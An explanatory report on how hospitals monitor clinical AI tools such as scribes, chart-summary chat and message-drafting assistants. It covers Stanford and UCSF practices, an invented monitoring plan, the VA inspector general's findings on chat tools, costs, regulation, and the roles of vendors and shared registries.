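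Open-ended questions are harder to monitor because nobody can write the right answers in advance. Stanford uses software to sort the questions by task, but clinicians agreed with its labels only about 70% of the time, so error rates for particular tasks are approximate. Only about 5% of users rate the answers. Two-thirds of their ratings are positive, but half of the summaries that Stanford checked automatically contained two or more claims that the patient's record didn't support.

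### How UCSF chose its measures

A hospital could measure hundreds of things about a scribe. *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how the University of California, San Francisco narrowed the list. Staff gathered measures from published studies and added others. A panel of clinicians, data scientists, researchers and AI officers rated each measure from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility. Measures that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility stayed on the list, and smaller groups worked out the sample, data source and analysis for each.

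The feasibility cut-off stops a hospital from adopting measures it can't collect, but it can also remove some of the most important ones. Suppose a panel gives "admissions caused by a wrong note" a 9 for importance and a 4 for feasibility. The cut-off would remove that measure but keep "minutes spent on notes" because the software already records it. A hospital that copies UCSF's method should keep a list of the important measures it rejected and check each year whether any has become practical to collect.

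### A plan for one message-drafting tool

The following example is a complete plan for an invented hospital that uses an AI tool to draft replies to patients' messages. Its clinicians send 5,000 AI-drafted replies a month, and audits usually find a serious error in about 5% of drafts.

| Signal | Frequency | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts written without the patient's medication list | Daily, automatic | More than 5 in a day | IT lead | Turn off drafts until the data feed works |
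| 200 test cases | Weekly, and before every known update | A missed emergency that the last version caught | Clinical informatics lead | Repeat the case; if it fails again, keep the old version or pause |
| Audit of 100 random drafts and the replies sent | Monthly | 10 drafts with serious errors, or one dangerous reply sent | Lead physician | Contact the patient at once if a dangerous reply went out; audit 300 more drafts |
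| Drafts sent unedited | Monthly | Up 10 percentage points | Lead physician | Audit 50 unedited replies |
| Patient reports | Weekly | One confirmed serious error | Patient safety officer | Correct the advice and write a test case |
| Emergency visits within 7 days of a reply | Monthly | The running total passes its alarm line | Data scientist | Trace each case back to the reply |
| Share of drafts that clinicians use | Quarterly | Below 10% twice in a row | Chief medical information officer | Improve the prompt or retire the tool |

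A monthly audit threshold of ten faulty drafts is a compromise between raising false alarms and missing real increases in errors. If the true error rate stays at 5%, the audit will still reach the threshold by chance in about 3% of months. If the rate doubles to 10%, the audit will reach it in only about 55% of months.

Each owner also needs a deputy who can deal with faults while the owner is away, for example when the lead physician takes a two-week holiday.

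### When to pause and when to retire

The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends a named steward for each model, a safety board and an agreed sequence of responses: pause, recalibrate, retire. A hospital can rarely recalibrate a language model it has bought, because it can't retrain the model, but it can change the prompt, go back to an earlier version or restrict the tool to safer tasks.

Suppose an alarm on the message tool has a 25% chance of being real, and a real fault would put a serious error in an extra 2% of replies. Investigating takes a working week, in which clinicians send 1,250 replies. If the tool stays on, the expected number of extra serious errors is 1,250 × 2% × 25%, or about six. If each draft saves a minute, pausing the tool adds about 21 hours to clinicians' work, or a little over three hours for each serious error avoided. Most hospitals would presumably accept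 the extra work, even though the alarm is probably false.

Turning off a tool that catches clinicians' mistakes can itself hurt patients. At Penda, a pause would have removed unsafe alerts along with many more sound ones. The hospital could instead turn off only the faulty kind of alert, or have a second clinician check the cases those alerts affect.

It may also be worth stopping a tool that does little good. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) reports that Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, considers it part of the job to end unsuccessful uses quickly. Stanford's senior executives sit on the AI committees instead of waiting for reports. This probably makes it easier to withdraw a tool that one department likes, since the people who control the budget have already seen the evidence.

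### How many hospitals monitor

The latest national figures on monitoring at US hospitals cover predictive AI and date from 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some of it after launch, and 58% did so for all or most of it. Another 18% answered "don't know", which is a poor sign because the survey was meant for the person at each hospital who knew most about its health IT.

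*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives 58.1% as the share of hospitals that monitored at all, but the figure appears to be the share that monitored most or all of their models. The survey also doesn't show how thorough the monitoring was, and a hospital that looks at a dashboard once a year could answer yes. AMIA's *Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care*, the abstract for a conference panel, describes robust, continuous monitoring as rare.

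Most of the hospitals (74%) held more than one group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter named four. Several groups may catch more problems than one, but each may assume that another is doing the monitoring. Stanford reduces that risk by making someone responsible for each metric.

No comparable figure seems to exist for language models. The 2025 survey analysed by Richwine and colleagues covers which tools hospitals use and who supplies them, but the published results don't include monitoring. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* gives some idea of hospitals' capacity. Of 25 health system executives, 92% said they evaluate outside vendors' AI before launch, but only 11 had a data platform or other environment to test it in. They also had no strong consensus on how to measure success. Twenty-five executives are too few to represent the country, and evaluating AI before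 launch is easier than monitoring it afterwards.

### Chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs

At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), general chat tools came into clinical use without anyone deciding to monitor them. The VA gives staff two such tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patient information. The VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) warned of a safety risk in January 2026 in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* and published full findings that June in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*.

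The inspectors examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another. Seventy-nine were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. Nobody at the VA centrally checked the prompts or their output. The VA was also piloting an AI scribe, which it had classed as "high-impact". Federal policy requires high-impact tools to be tested before launch and monitored afterwards. The VA had not classed the chat tools as high-impact, although staff used them for much the same work.

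VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine points to existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record. One leader said the guidance was to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". However, a doctor who corrects a wrong dose can't know that colleagues in other hospitals are correcting the same one. The guidance still has some justification, because central approval of every prompt would be slow and the White House had told agencies to remove needless barriers to AI.

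The VA's safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. But the system had no category for AI, and the VA had no way to identify notes that a chat tool had drafted, so the lack of reports doesn't show that the tools were harmless. Someone reporting a medication error might never learn that AI was involved. Duke University's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) warns that existing safety systems have difficulty detecting AI risks.

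The inspectors did not measure how often the chat tools made mistakes, so we don't know how large the risk is. They used Copilot Chat themselves to go through their evidence, but with standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and they checked the output against the originals.

After the January warning, the VA added patient safety staff to an AI committee and began work on an AI category for safety reports. It accepted two of the three recommendations outright and the other in principle, and aims to complete all three by April 2027. It plans to specify which clinical uses it permits and to require testing and monitoring for them.

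### What it costs

Figures for the cost of monitoring a single model are scarce, but some hospital budget figures are available. In a Black Book Research survey of 182 hospital leaders, the median hospital allocated 4.2% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety to AI governance and safety (described in Advisory Board, 2025). Large health systems allocated 6.8% and small hospitals 2.3%.

Running a language model can cost less than paying people to check it. ChatEHR's open-ended chat costs Stanford about $1,500 a month in model fees, or 16 cents a query. At that price, running the 200 test cases in the invented plan every week would cost about $140 a month. Auditing 100 drafts a month at five minutes each, with a second clinician repeating 20 of them, would take ten hours. At $120 an hour, the physician wage that Shah and colleagues use, the audit would cost $1,200 a month, excluding time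 spent investigating alarms.

In the survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, hospitals with any AI reported about nine uses on average. At ten hours a month each, monitoring nine uses would take 90 hours, more than half of a full-time clinician's month. Scheduling tools need less clinical review than this, but checking a chart summary takes much longer than five minutes.

Small hospitals pay more for each output they monitor, because the sample needed for a given precision hardly depends on how many outputs there are. The $1,200 audit costs $2.40 per reply at a hospital that sends 500 replies a month and 2.4 cents at one that sends 50,000. Small hospitals also have less money, and the Black Book survey suggests that they spend a smaller share of it on AI safety. This may help explain why small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to evaluate their predictive AI for accuracy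 and bias in the study by Chang and colleagues.

Time savings don't automatically pay for monitoring. Stanford estimates that ChatEHR's chat function saves $2.2 million a year, based on 100 daily users who each ask three questions and save an assumed ten minutes per question. Even if that assumption is right, the saved time is spread across 100 people's days, and the hospital would still have to pay an auditor's salary. Scientific American quotes Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, asking whether AI would be viable if it improved care but raised costs by a hypothetical 20%.

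To keep costs down, Kellogg and colleagues recommend having LLM judges and other automated checks screen outputs often, with people reviewing the flagged cases less often. They expect only a minority of models to need individual monitoring. People would still have to recalibrate the judges periodically, which would reduce the savings.

### What is compulsory and what is voluntary

In the United States, the FDA oversees software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes administrative software from this category, along with some software that advises clinicians, provided it meets conditions that include letting the clinician review the basis for the advice. The FDA therefore often doesn't oversee scribes or message-drafting tools, but it does oversee software that looks for clots on a scan. About 76% of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 were for radiology,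 according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*.

FDA oversight doesn't guarantee monitoring either. In a review cited by Dolin and colleagues, only 9% of registered tools had a surveillance plan. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* names monitoring after launch as one of four critical gaps in US regulation. One of its examples is a voice-based system that completed 94% of its questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatments, a difference that a single completion rate would have hidden.

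The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, issued the main US guidance for hospitals in September 2025. It calls for formal governance, continuing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of AI-related safety events, but Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe it as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. The Joint Commission has since added a voluntary certification that covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular product works, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The guidance may still spread widely, since the Joint Commission (2025) spoke of reaching more than 80% of US healthcare organisations when it announced the partnership.

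The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. A scribe that only writes up conversations may not count as high-risk. Hospitals that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions, assign people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs and suspend it if it appears dangerous. Article 72 requires the supplier to run its own monitoring. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests dividing the work in the purchase contract and recording both the system's errors and how often doctors override it. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028, so older guides may give the wrong date.

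NHS England published guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. The guidance is advisory, but it refers to a clinical safety standard that NHS organisations must follow when they introduce health software.

### Hospitals, vendors or a shared registry

Hospitals are best placed to tell whether a model works for their own patients because they hold the recordings, charts and records of later admissions, and can see what clinicians do with the model's drafts. But many lack the staff and test systems to do this, and Healthcare Innovation reports that some have difficulty testing AI built into a vendor's platform.

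A vendor can spot faults that are too rare for one hospital to notice. Suppose a fault affects one reply in 20,000. The invented hospital would see one case every four months and would probably treat it as a fluke. A vendor with 200 such customers would see about 50 cases a month if the hospitals reported them. Stanford HAI suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to monitor their products after launch.

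A vendor loses business if it announces a high error rate, and it may also decide what counts as an error, as the makers of Polaris partly did. In the Black Book survey, 80% of hospital leaders said vendors' claims were difficult to verify without formal governance. A legal duty to monitor would produce more data, but the data would still not be independent. Vendors may also lack access to records of the patient's later care, so they could count a reply as a success even if the patient ended up in hospital.

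For some tools, the company that supplies the patient record system also supplies the model. Among hospitals that use AI to write patient messages, 77% rely solely on their record supplier, according to Richwine and colleagues. If the hospital allows it, such a company could link drafts to later admissions more easily than an outside vendor could. But the hospital would then depend on one company for the model, the records and the evaluation of both. Hospitals that write the prompts themselves have a milder conflict of interest, because the team that built a tool may be reluctant to find fault with it.

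Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work for a developer, propose that developers track drift and system stability and that hospitals check whether professional tools are safe in daily use. This division is sensible, but a hospital that leaves drift entirely to the developer is trusting the developer to notice damage from its own updates. The hospital could check for drift independently, at little cost, by rerunning a small set of secret test cases.

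A shared registry could pool error reports from many hospitals without leaving the vendor in charge. It would need common definitions, which hospitals don't yet have, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that separate data systems and privacy rules make sharing difficult. It would also need a count of the outputs produced at each hospital, or a widely used model would look worse than a bad one that few hospitals use. Hospital staff report only a small share of the harm they see, so a registry built on voluntary reports would miss most errors.

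Small hospitals could share the audits. If ten hospitals using the same message tool each reviewed 40 random drafts a month by the same rules, each would spend a little over three hours a month on the reviews. Together they would have 400 drafts, enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points if the rate is similar everywhere. A single hospital's 40 drafts would reveal only a large problem there, so each hospital would still need its own test cases and a way for patients to report mistakes.
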